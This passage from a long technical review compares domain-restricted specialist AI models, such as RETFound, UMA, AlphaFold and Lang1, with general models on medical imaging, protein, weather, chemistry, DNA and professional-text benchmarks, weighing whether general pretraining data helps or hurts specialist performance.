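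These networks learned much faster than networks with ordinary random starting weights. With 10,000 retinal images, they also gained about three-quarters of the benefit shown for ImageNet in the table above. Much of the apparent transfer was therefore better optimisation, which a developer could get without giving the medical network any photographic features.

The reusable features were mostly in the lowest layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges. Copying only the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. Raghu and colleagues then replaced that layer with Gabor filters, striped patterns that a short formula can generate, and training went just as well. A restricted model can therefore have those features without learning them from everyday photographs.

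Larger networks may reuse more of what they learned in pretraining. Mustafa and colleagues found that the deeper layers of their largest networks changed less during fine-tuning when pretraining had used more photographs, though they call this evidence exploratory. Raghu and colleagues had already found that large networks change less during training even when they start from random weights, so smaller changes may not indicate reuse.

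Retinal models can be used to test the third explanation, data volume. RETFound, the best-known of them, was trained on 904,170 colour photographs of the retina, while a later variant, RETFound-Green, used 75,000, according to *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data and 400 times less* (2024). The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that RETFound-Green, which also used a different training method, gave comparable or better results. The number of images is therefore a poor guide to how well a specialist model will perform.

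### General models against RETFound

RETFound has about 300 million parameters and is an adapted specialist, since its developers trained it on ImageNet before retinal images. They also tested a version pretrained only on retinal images. In several eye-disease tasks, RETFound came first and a model pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs came second, ahead of the retina-only version, according to *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, the paper that introduced RETFound. But the photographic model had about 15 times as many images as the retina-only version, all with human labels, so the result doesn't show that photographs are better per image.

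The general models have since grown. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabeled photographs and DINOv3 from 1.7 billion. Zhou, who led the development of RETFound, compared two versions of it with the best version of each general model. The last column shows how well the models predicted diseases such as stroke and heart failure in a different population.

| Model | Pretraining images | Parameters | Average AUROC, ten tasks | AUROC, new population |
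|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 142 million photographs | 1.1 billion | 0.800 | 0.560 |
| DINOv3 large | 1.7 billion photographs | 0.3 billion | 0.816 | 0.549 |
| RETFound | ImageNet, then 904,000 retinal images | 0.3 billion | 0.809 | 0.571 |
| RETFound-DINOv2 | 142 million photographs, then 904,000 retinal images | 0.3 billion | 0.830 | 0.599 |

RETFound-DINOv2 scored 0.014 higher on the ten tasks and led the general models by a wider margin in the new population, although every score there was close to chance. It was trained on both photographs and retinal images, so the result supports adding retinal images but provides little evidence about the effect of leaving photographs out. When the models were fine-tuned on only a tenth of the labelled data, DINOv3 was slightly ahead, at 0.728 to 0.720.

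Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap between specialist and general models is narrowing. The specialist RETFound-DINOv2 led the best DINOv2 model by 0.030 and the best DINOv3 model by 0.014. Scores did not rise consistently with model size. The small DINOv3 model averaged 0.801, a slightly larger version 0.670, and the largest one tested 0.605. All the models had the same fine-tuning schedule, which may have suited some badly, though the ranking was similar with linear probing.

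A smaller general model is often enough. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound with ImageNet-trained networks of 27 to 29 million parameters. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, the best small network was 97.96 percent accurate and RETFound 97.29 percent. On retinal swelling, they scored 99.24 and 99.06 percent respectively, too close to perfect to reveal much. RETFound did better only at grading the severity of diabetic eye disease, with 71.15 percent, a lead of 1.54 points according to ReachMD. That task required fine distinctions between five grades, some with more images than others.

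Isztl and colleagues also trained four networks from random weights, which did much worse than in 2019. Pretrained networks were on average 5 to 18 points more accurate, depending on the task. The gains were about 9 and 18 points on the two tasks with more than 110,000 images each, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of network probably matters. Three of the four were transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than the convolutional networks of 2019 and so usually need more data. On retinal swelling, pretraining added 20 points for one transformer but only 4 for the convolutional network. Isztl and colleagues also altered the training images very little, which makes it harder to learn from a small collection. The networks that started from random weights were not pretrained on unlabelled retinal images, so a well-built restricted model should do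 better than they did.

Adding text may give general pretraining another advantage. *VOLMO* (2026) describes an eye-care model that takes both images and text as input. On 8 of 12 conditions, its 2-billion-parameter version beat RETFound models fine-tuned for each disease. This version is also several times larger than RETFound, so the comparison can't show how much the text contributed.

### Slides, scans and electron microscopes

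*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen features from the small, base and large versions of DINOv3 (roughly 20, 90 and 300 million parameters) on a much wider range of images. The table gives the best DINOv3 result for each task. Dice measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, from 0 to 100, and the neuron score counts wrongly split and merged cells.

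| Images and task | Measure | DINOv3 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | AUROC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| CT scans, 18 abnormalities | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph-node slides, cancer | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Whole-body PET and CT, tumour outlines | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |
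| Electron microscopy, tracing neurons | Error, lower is better | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |

In radiology, pretraining on everyday photographs worked about as well as medical pretraining, or better. Data volume may explain much of this. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million captioned images from research articles, and CT-CLIP on only about 50,000 scans with their reports. A specialist CT model trained on far more scans might outperform models pretrained on photographs.

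The result for slides is stronger evidence against the general model, because UNI, a pathology model, was tested in the same frozen way. DINOv3 did no better than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which scored 0.842, despite having trained on over a thousand times as many photographs. DINOv3's base version scored 0.805, lower than its small version. But better photographic pretraining can still help with slides. In REMEDIS, which used slides from the same collection, the photographic starting point scored 0.916 after training on the task, compared with 0.856 for an ImageNet model.

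The comparisons for PET and electron microscopy are less fair, because training could adjust the specialist models' whole network to the task. On neurons, DINOv3's error also fell steeply with size, from 3.94 for the small version to 1.78 for the large one. Liu and colleagues found no such consistent trend on X-rays, where larger models and sharper images sometimes lowered the score. Three model sizes are too few to predict how any of these trends would continue.

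### Why some images resist transfer

Pathology slides are enormous, so software cuts them into small squares before a network processes them. REMEDIS combined 16,384 squares for each patient. A photograph usually has one large subject, which a network can often recognise by its outline, but a square of tissue may have no main subject, and the evidence of cancer is in the texture and arrangement of cells. Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 therefore captures shapes and structures well but misses the fine texture that pathology and electron microscopy need.

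Volumes create a different difficulty because DINOv3 accepts only flat images. Liu and colleagues gave it one slice at a time and combined the results. This was enough to detect abnormalities in CT scans, where a disease often shows clearly in a single slice. But to trace a neuron, a model has to follow it from slice to slice. In one collection, the slices were 40 nanometres apart and each pixel was 4 nanometres wide, so a thin branch could move a long way between images.

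Brightness also means something different in a scan. In a photograph it depends on the lighting, and self-supervised training often changes the colours at random to teach the network to ignore them. In a PET scan, brightness shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, which is how doctors find tumours. Liu and colleagues found that DINOv3's features followed anatomy in PET images and missed the active regions. Training a network to ignore brightness could plausibly make this worse. For a similar reason, Azizi and colleagues stopped blurring X-rays during pretraining in 2021, because blur might hide signs of disease.

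Telescope images should have some of the same problems. Astronomers calibrate brightness to measure how much light an object emits, the important source may be only a few pixels wide, and the instrument may record wavelengths that ordinary cameras don't. Features learned from photographs could still help sort galaxies by shape, but they seem much less suited to measuring a faint star's brightness. This prediction is based on how the images are made, and only a comparison on astronomical data could confirm it.

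### Leaving out text or leaving out photographs

DINOv2 and DINOv3 show that a strong general image model can be trained without text. On chest X-rays, DINOv3 performed about as well as BiomedCLIP, which learned from captions, so excluding text seems to do little harm when the task is to recognise something in an image. But a model trained without text can't follow a written question or draft a report, which matters more for a system like VOLMO.

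Photographs are still human data. People choose what to photograph and put it in the middle of the frame, and many pictures show faces, homes and social occasions. DINOv3's photographs came from Instagram. This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's safety proposal because a model trained on such images has probably learned less about human judgement than one trained on text, but it has certainly learned something about people. A developer who wants a model with no knowledge of people would have to exclude both text and everyday photographs.

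In experiments, excluding everyday photographs from training reduced performance only slightly for convolutional networks trained on 100,000 or more retinal images, but a lot for transformers trained from random weights. Developers can reduce this loss with suitable weight scales, formula-based filters and smaller networks. They can also pool data from across medicine. *Self-supervised Learning from 100 Million Medical Images* (2022) describes pretraining on more than 105 million X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and ultrasound images, over 100 times the number of retinal photographs used for RETFound. A model trained on that collection from random weights would be a much stronger test of domain restriction than a network trained on only a few thousand labelled scans.

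## Scientific models that remain ahead of general ones

Most leading medical image models were first trained on everyday photographs, but many of the best models in the natural sciences never trained on photographs or ordinary text. The success of these scientific models is the strongest evidence that general models don't always perform best. It is weaker evidence about the effect of leaving out general data, because these models differ from general ones in many other ways.

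### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Its accuracy is regularly competitive with laboratory experiments, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which holds more than 260 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

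AlphaFold 3 is domain-restricted in the strict sense, because it learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured structures, and from the sequences of related proteins. It is also small. In *protein lms*, a survey of protein models, arogozhnikov (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 and 3 both have fewer than 1 billion parameters, perhaps because the Protein Data Bank is much smaller than the available collections of protein sequences.

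The systems that have since improved on AlphaFold 3 are also specialized. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that its drug-design system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to proteins. The company is keeping the system proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it is strictly domain-restricted, and Scientific American reports that developers of open tools have to guess how to achieve similar results. Biohub (2026) released an open alternative, ESMFold2, together with ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

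Isomorphic Labs' result compares two specialist models, so it shows that specialist methods are still improving but doesn't measure their lead over general models. General AI agents can call one of these specialist models as a tool when a task requires a protein structure, so their developers have little reason to train a general model to predict structures itself.

### Weather forecasts

A weather model takes a grid of current temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities and predicts the same grid some hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora are both domain-restricted models. GenCast produces many possible forecasts from the same starting point, which indicates how uncertain the weather is. It trained on about four decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with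 a physical forecasting model. Aurora trained on a wider mixture of weather and climate data, then on narrower tasks such as predicting air pollution.

These models became known for outperforming conventional forecasting, in which supercomputers solve physical equations. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites GraphCast, GenCast's predecessor, as a specialist that surpassed those traditional systems. That result does not directly show how GraphCast compares with a general AI model.

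A language model would struggle even to take in the problem as text. A global grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. With 80 values at each point, one snapshot contains about 83 million numbers, or roughly 300 million tokens at three or four tokens per number. A developer could remove this obstacle without giving up broad training by having a general model take in the grid directly, as image models take in pixels.

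### Forces between atoms

To simulate a drug or a battery material, chemists need to know how strongly its atoms push and pull on one another. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates this from quantum physics, but ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as much computation. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of Meta models, also called UMA, that approximate DFT with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The models take the type and position of each atom, and optionally the electric charge and spin, and predict the energy of the structure and the force on each atom.

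UMA was trained on about 500 million structures from five collections, which cover solid materials, catalysts, molecules, molecular crystals and metal-organic frameworks (porous materials that can absorb gases). All the energies and forces came from DFT calculations. UMA is domain-restricted because its training data contains no text or photographs, but it combines fields that most earlier models treated separately, which makes it a good test of breadth within science.

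Wood and colleagues compared models trained on data pooled across fields with models trained on a single field, and found that which did better depended on model size. Among small ordinary networks, the pooled model always did worse. At 700 million parameters, the pooled model had lower errors except on forces in molecules, where both kinds of model already had very small errors. The single-field models of this size often overfitted when predicting forces.

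The capacity and data-budget accounts together predict this pattern. A small network lacks the capacity for five fields, while a large one has enough but can exhaust the data from a single field. The comparison can't give a compute multiplier, because the pooled model could also draw on more structures in total.

Wood and colleagues found a way to reduce the competition in small models. Each layer of the network normally multiplies its input by one matrix of learned weights. They replaced that matrix with a weighted sum of several:

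y = (α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α_kW_k) × x

The network calculates the shares α from the chemical elements, charge, spin and type of DFT calculation, but not from the positions of the atoms. The shares therefore stay fixed during a simulation, so the program can add up the matrices once at the start. The medium version of UMA has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. With this design, even the small pooled model roughly matched small specialists.

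The table compares the medium model's force errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, with those of the best published single-field model in each of the five fields.

| Field | UMA medium | Best single-field model |
|---|---|---|
| Solid materials | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| Catalysts | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Molecules | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Molecular crystals | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Metal-organic frameworks | 10.3 | 7.2 |

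The specialists still lead in three fields. In the two where UMA leads, the specialists are small versions of their design. They do much better when compared with the small UMA model, with a lower error on molecules (7.4 against 8.6) and a slightly higher one on molecular crystals (5.4 against 5.0). Part of UMA's lead in those two fields therefore probably comes from its size rather than its breadth.

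UMA compares more favourably on energy. Its errors in predicting how strongly molecules stick to catalysts are about 80 percent lower than those of earlier specialist models. But UMA calculates this energy from the differences between several total energies, while most earlier models predicted it directly, and Wood and colleagues think this difference in method may explain some of the gain.

Low errors on DFT data also don't guarantee a useful simulation. *UniFFBench* (2025) tests UMA and similar models against laboratory measurements. The models' raw speeds differed fourfold, but their practical efficiency, which accounts for failed simulations, differed more than 53-fold.

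### DNA models and the choice of species

Biologists have trained dozens of models on DNA sequences, usually by having them predict hidden letters or the next letter. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 of these models on 100 tasks, such as recognising where a gene's activity begins. It used linear probing, which leaves the pretrained model frozen. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

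Larger models generally scored higher. The rank correlation between size and average score was 0.57, and models above 1 billion parameters averaged 0.538, compared with 0.463 for those below 200 million. But twelve of the benchmark's 13 categories concern eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals. Evo-1, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained only on the DNA of bacteria and other simple cells, scored 0.298, while MutBERT, which has 86 million parameters and was trained on human data, scored 0.529.

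Evo-1's architecture is also unique in the benchmark, so its low score could have more than one cause. Ledneva and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of models that have the same type of architecture and divide DNA into tokens the same way.

| Comparison of training data | Pairs | Average lead of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Many species, compared with human only | 6 | +0.018 |
| Many species, compared with microbes only | 2 | +0.084 |
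| Eukaryotic genes, compared with many species | 1 | +0.063 |

Training on microbes lowered scores, especially for finding splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin the copies of their genes. The microbial model scored 0.222 lower there. Training on many species instead of humans alone helped much less on average, but it raised the score on the six plant tasks in all six pairs, by an average of 0.034. Human DNA was therefore a poorer preparation for plant tasks than a mixture of species, but the comparison doesn't show that human DNA does harm, because it included no model without pretraining.

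More varied training data wasn't always better, either. In the last row, a model trained on selected eukaryotic genes beat one trained on a broader collection, although this is only one comparison and other differences between the models may explain it. LucaOne, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on DNA and proteins from many species, scored highest on the plant tasks (0.508). PlantCaduceus, a 225-million-parameter model specialized in plants, scored 0.357. It was the best model below 300 million parameters, so its narrow training may have partly made up for its smaller size.

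Nearly all these models are domain-restricted, and GENEB doesn't include a general language model, so its results can't show whether English text would help a DNA model. They do support choosing data close to the target, and sometimes pooling related species.

### Larger protein models that predict mutations worse

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. Researchers often use them to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. The usual score is

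score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a sequence. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a sequence with a low P is likely to work badly. The model can make this prediction without laboratory measurements of mutations.

Larger models keep getting better at predicting amino acids, but not at predicting the effects of mutations. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reversal in three families of models.

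| Family | Better sizes | Larger sizes that do worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million, 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 0.3, a harmless substitute 0.2 and a harmful one 0.001. The two mutations score −0.4 and −5.7, so they are easy to tell apart. If a larger model gives the original 0.999, the other 19 amino acids share the remaining 0.001, and every mutation looks harmful. A very small model gives all the amino acids similar probabilities, so every mutation looks harmless.

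Hou and colleagues found both problems in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. The 150-million-parameter ESM2 model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, while the smallest and largest models had correlations below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. Near that value, ESM2 models of every size did about equally well.

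Several results suggest that the plateau depends on the method. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that larger ProGen3 models gained more from further training on laboratory measurements and could generate working proteins from a wider range of families. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* reports no sign that performance has stopped improving as sequence databases grow, although newer data sometimes made predictions worse.

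Every model in the table is domain-restricted, so these plateaus, often used as an argument for small specialists, only compare specialists of different sizes. If specialists really have stopped improving, a general model that kept improving could eventually overtake them. One possible reason, which arogozhnikov suggests, is that sequences alone don't carry enough information about what proteins do. Simple methods that add three-dimensional structure and alignments of related proteins already beat billion-parameter sequence models, and arogozhnikov suggests that written descriptions of a protein's function might also help.

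The plateaus also show a weakness in the compute multiplier. Measured by loss, the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 is worth far more compute than the 650-million-parameter version, even though it is worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A multiplier for a scientific field should therefore be based on both loss and performance on the predictions scientists need.

### Predictions from hospital notes

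The clearest direct comparison between a specialist model and general ones comes from hospital operations, a field that relies heavily on text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a family of language models called Lang1 at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The models use a patient's notes to predict, for example, whether the patient will return within 30 days or whether an insurer will refuse to pay.

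Before fine-tuning on the five tasks, both general and specialist models did poorly on four of them. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, with AUROC 3.64 to 6.75 percent higher. It also did well on records from another health system, so it hadn't just learned patterns specific to one hospital.

Lang1 isn't domain-restricted, because about 89 percent of its training data was general text (627 billion tokens from the internet, compared with 80 billion from hospital records). Like the results for the early-exposure models in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, its result supports adding field data early but doesn't test removing general data. Even a version trained only on the hospital records would not suit a developer who wants a model without knowledge of people, because people wrote those records.

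General language training also seems to help with records in a more rigid format. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) adapts general language models to lists of diagnoses, tests and treatments. One of these models, Mistral-7B, performed substantially worse when the researchers replaced the written name of each event with an arbitrary code, evidently because it had been using what it had learned about those words in general training.

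*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports that small general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. Medical questions and answers are common on the web, but private hospital notes are not, so Lang1's lead may depend on data that the general models never had.

### What these fields have in common

All these specialist models had a lot of suitable data to train on. Weather services have decades of measurements, biologists have sequenced billions of proteins, and chemists can run more DFT calculations whenever they can pay for them. Little of this data is in the text that general models train on. For example, the web has many papers about the forces between atoms but few of the millions of numbers behind them.

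Some specialists also have physical laws built into their architecture. If a chemist rotates a molecule, its energy E stays the same and the forces F rotate with it:

E(Rx) = E(x) and F(Rx) = R × F(x)

Here x stands for the positions of the atoms and R for any rotation. UMA's network satisfies these rules by design, while an ordinary network has to learn them from examples. Building in the rules reduces the amount of training data needed, but it isn't always necessary. AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the built-in geometry of AlphaFold 2 and learned from randomly rotated structures instead.

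Language models are also at a disadvantage in simulations because they produce output as tokens. A simulation of 1,000 atoms needs 3,000 numbers for the forces at each step, and may run for a million steps. The small UMA model computes 16 steps a second on one processor. A language model that wrote each number in three tokens would have to produce 144,000 tokens a second to match that speed. UMA also needs more precise arithmetic than language models do. Training it at the low precision standard for language models made some of its predictions 20 to 50 percent less accurate, until Wood and colleagues switched to higher precision for the last stage.

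None of these advantages comes from excluding general data. A developer could give a general model the same measurements, add a component with built-in rotational symmetry and let it output numbers directly. The specialist's lead would then depend on whether the general data improved or worsened the general model's performance.

### The case that narrow models stay ahead

Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that general data interferes with a model's performance in a specialized field. They call models that concentrate on one narrow field "monotropic", a term from a theory of autism in which attention goes deeply into a few interests. They propose that a monotropic model does better in its field than a general model of the same capacity, and that its lead grows as the general model covers more fields. They also argue that scale can't fully remove a general model's errors in technical subjects,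 because the model learns from text that mixes correct and incorrect statements.

The proposition about capacity assumes that the fields are largely independent, so learning one doesn't help with another. This rules out transfer, the main reason to expect a general model to win. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that transfer matters here and that exactly how the narrow model's lead grows as it becomes more specialised is an open question. Even with independent fields, the lead shouldn't last if capacity can grow. In the simple networks that Huang and colleagues analysed, the general network matched the specialist once it was wide enough to hold the features of every task.

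Mini-Enedina is a 37.5-million-parameter demonstration model trained on simulations of how beams bend under a load. It reached a perplexity of 1.08, meaning it gave the correct next token an average probability of about 93 percent, and all its outputs had a valid structure. This shows that a tiny model can learn a very regular task. But a valid structure doesn't guarantee a correct calculation, and a single small model can't show how the gap changes with size.

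### Neglect or a real limit

The main objection to all this evidence is that nobody has trained a frontier-scale general model on the same data. Perhaps general models trail only because their developers have neglected these fields. Language models with extra scientific training, such as Intern-S1-Pro, partly address this objection, but they are not frontier models trained on all of UMA's structures or GenCast's weather records.

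The objection is convincing for hospital notes. The general models that Lang1 outperformed received the same kind of fine-tuning but were not trained on the 80 billion tokens of hospital records. Continuing to train a large general model on those records might well reverse the result.

It is also plausible for atomic forces. Wood and colleagues put UMA's training budget at around 10²² operations, and the largest language models use thousands of times as much. They found that pooling data becomes more useful as models grow, at least across related kinds of chemistry. They also suspect that UMA's dataset now limits its accuracy more than its architecture does. If so, extra compute would help only with more data, but that data could come from more DFT calculations rather than general text.

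The objection is weaker for protein sequences, where developers have already tried very large models. The 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM did worse at predicting the effects of mutations than the 3-billion-parameter version, so the field needed more than compute. Neglect could still explain why other data is missing. According to *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, ProGen3 trained on 1.5 trillion amino-acid tokens. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a developer could add a protein dataset of that size without displacing much else.

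Companies may also neglect specialist models. Google DeepMind broke up the original AlphaFold team in July 2026, and DeepTech's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) reports that most of the AlphaFold paper's authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, including the general model Gemini. DeepTech sees this as a sign of stagnation in protein AI. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* says that DeepMind did so because AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and outside researchers were already continuing the work. Either way, if companies put more people and computing power into general models, those models could overtake specialist ones for reasons unrelated to the breadth of their data.

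Even if specialists lead because developers of general models have neglected scientific data, it would not follow that restricting a model to one domain makes it perform worse. A general model trained on all the protein or weather data might only match the specialist. To outperform it, the general model would also have to benefit from its text, photographs and other data from outside the domain.

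UMA's data would suit the simulated-chemistry experiment described earlier. Text would be the outside data, and every model would read atoms and produce forces in the same way. If the models trained with text led while new structures were still plentiful, and their lead, measured in compute, grew with model size, the specialists' present lead would be temporary.

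## Language models built for one profession or science

Developers have built language models for finance, medicine, law, programming and biology, and have compared many of them with successive general models. The general models have usually performed better. But most of the specialized models they outperformed were smaller or older, and most had also been trained on a lot of general text.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

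In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens from a collection that was 51 percent financial and 49 percent general (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023), so, like Lang1, it isn't domain-restricted. It did better on most financial tasks than the open general models of the time, including one with 176 billion parameters.

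OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT on tasks that Bloomberg had used. For each task, the last column of the table gives the score of a small model trained for that task alone. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
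|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone of news and posts about a company | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Calculating answers from company reports | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

BloombergGPT beat ChatGPT at classifying headlines and identifying names, but beat GPT-4 only at identifying names. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have done better on the other tasks because they were larger. OpenAI had also trained them to follow instructions, which probably helped on the tasks that involved calculation.

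The small models did best on headlines and names. The one that found names was a simple statistical model trained only on similar financial agreements, so it was domain-restricted in the strict sense. When the same kind of model was trained on general text instead, its score fell from 83 to 17. A tiny specialized model can beat a much larger general one, but it may work only on text very close to its training data.

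### Medprompt

In November 2023, Microsoft researchers tested whether GPT-4 needed medical training to beat Med-PaLM 2 (Nori, Lee and colleagues, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Google had made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4 percent with five fixed examples in its prompt, compared with 86.5 percent for Med-PaLM 2. With a prompting method called Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent.

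Medprompt first has GPT-4 answer a set of training questions and write out its reasoning, then discards the questions it got wrong. For each new question, software picks the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

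Med-PaLM 2 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of nine sets of medical questions when GPT-4 had an ordinary prompt. With a new prompt, Medprompt, and no change to either model's training, GPT-4 scored higher on eight sets and tied on the other, although one of those eight leads was a single question out of 500.

The first comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because Med-PaLM 2's scores relied on elaborate prompting that called the model up to 44 times per question. However, Medprompt gave GPT-4 solved medical questions as examples. The study is good evidence that a strong general model can do well on medical exam questions without medical fine-tuning, but it can't show how Med-PaLM 2's training data helped or hurt it.

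### o1-ioi and o3

In 2024 OpenAI adapted its reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the resulting model, o1-ioi, which received extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and used a hand-designed procedure to choose which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Software then grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs.

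OpenAI also measured the models on CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | CodeForces rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 134 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 407 |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 |

The later general model o3 scored 395.64 points on the 2024 IOI problems without the hand-designed procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In the contest itself, o1-ioi had scored 213, and it reached 362.14 when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. o3 had learned to check its own solutions, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one.

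o3 also had far more training compute than o1, and OpenAI doesn't report a version of o3 with the same extra training and selection procedure. The comparison therefore shows how quickly a new general model can overtake a specialist made from an older one. It says nothing about whether programming data alone would have worked better or worse than a broad mixture, since both systems had broad training.

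Hand-designed selection can still help a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI.

### Intern-S1-Pro and the biology specialist

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the most ambitious recent claim for general models. The model has a trillion parameters, uses about 22 billion of them for each token, and handles both scientific and everyday tasks. The paper compares it with a specialist model on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, and reports that both were trained on the same underlying biological data. Intern-S1-Pro's average score was 52.45, compared with 39.24 for the specialist.

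The specialist model came from the same laboratory. In *Biology-Instructions* (2024), He, Ren and colleagues made it by further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on biological sequences and then on more than 3 million questions and answers about them. The last column of the table shows the best published result they list for each task from models built for that task.

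| Task | 8B specialist | Intern-S1-Pro | Best single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 | 69.00 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 | 88.90 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 | 79.00 |
| RNA–protein interaction | 74.26 | 58.51 | 93.20 |
| Type of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 | 85.73 |

Intern-S1-Pro won 17 of the 21 tasks, but fluorescence and enzyme function account for nearly half of its lead in the average. The specialist's score of 2.57 on fluorescence is a rank correlation of about 0.03, so it had learned almost nothing about the task. A shallow neural network scored 69 on the same task, so the 8-billion-parameter model's failure doesn't reflect a limit on specialists in general. If the test sets and scoring match, the single-task models beat Intern-S1-Pro on 18 of the 21 tasks.

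At least three differences between the two models could explain Intern-S1-Pro's lead:

- **Size and compute.** Intern-S1-Pro has 125 times as many parameters. Its latest stage of pretraining covered 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. The specialist's biological training took about 1,200 hours of work by single A100 processors, which could have performed at most about 1.4 × 10^21 operations.
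- **General data.** Intern-S1-Pro learned biology together with many other subjects. The specialist learned it after Llama's general training, and updated many of its layers only through small added matrices, a cheaper method called LoRA.
- **Rewritten text.** Intern-S1-Pro's developers turned the biological data into more fluent text. For scientific tasks with very short answers, they also describe having a strong model write out the reasoning. This could add knowledge that the original data did not contain.

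The developers conclude that general and specialised abilities strengthen each other. They may be right, but model size or the rewriting of the data could each explain the result alone. To separate these three explanations, they could train the 8-billion-parameter model on the rewritten data, then train two models of equal size on that data, one with general data mixed in and one without.

### What the losing specialists had in common

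None of the four main specialists left out general data, and each general rival had some other advantage.

| Specialist | General training | Rival | Rival's other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
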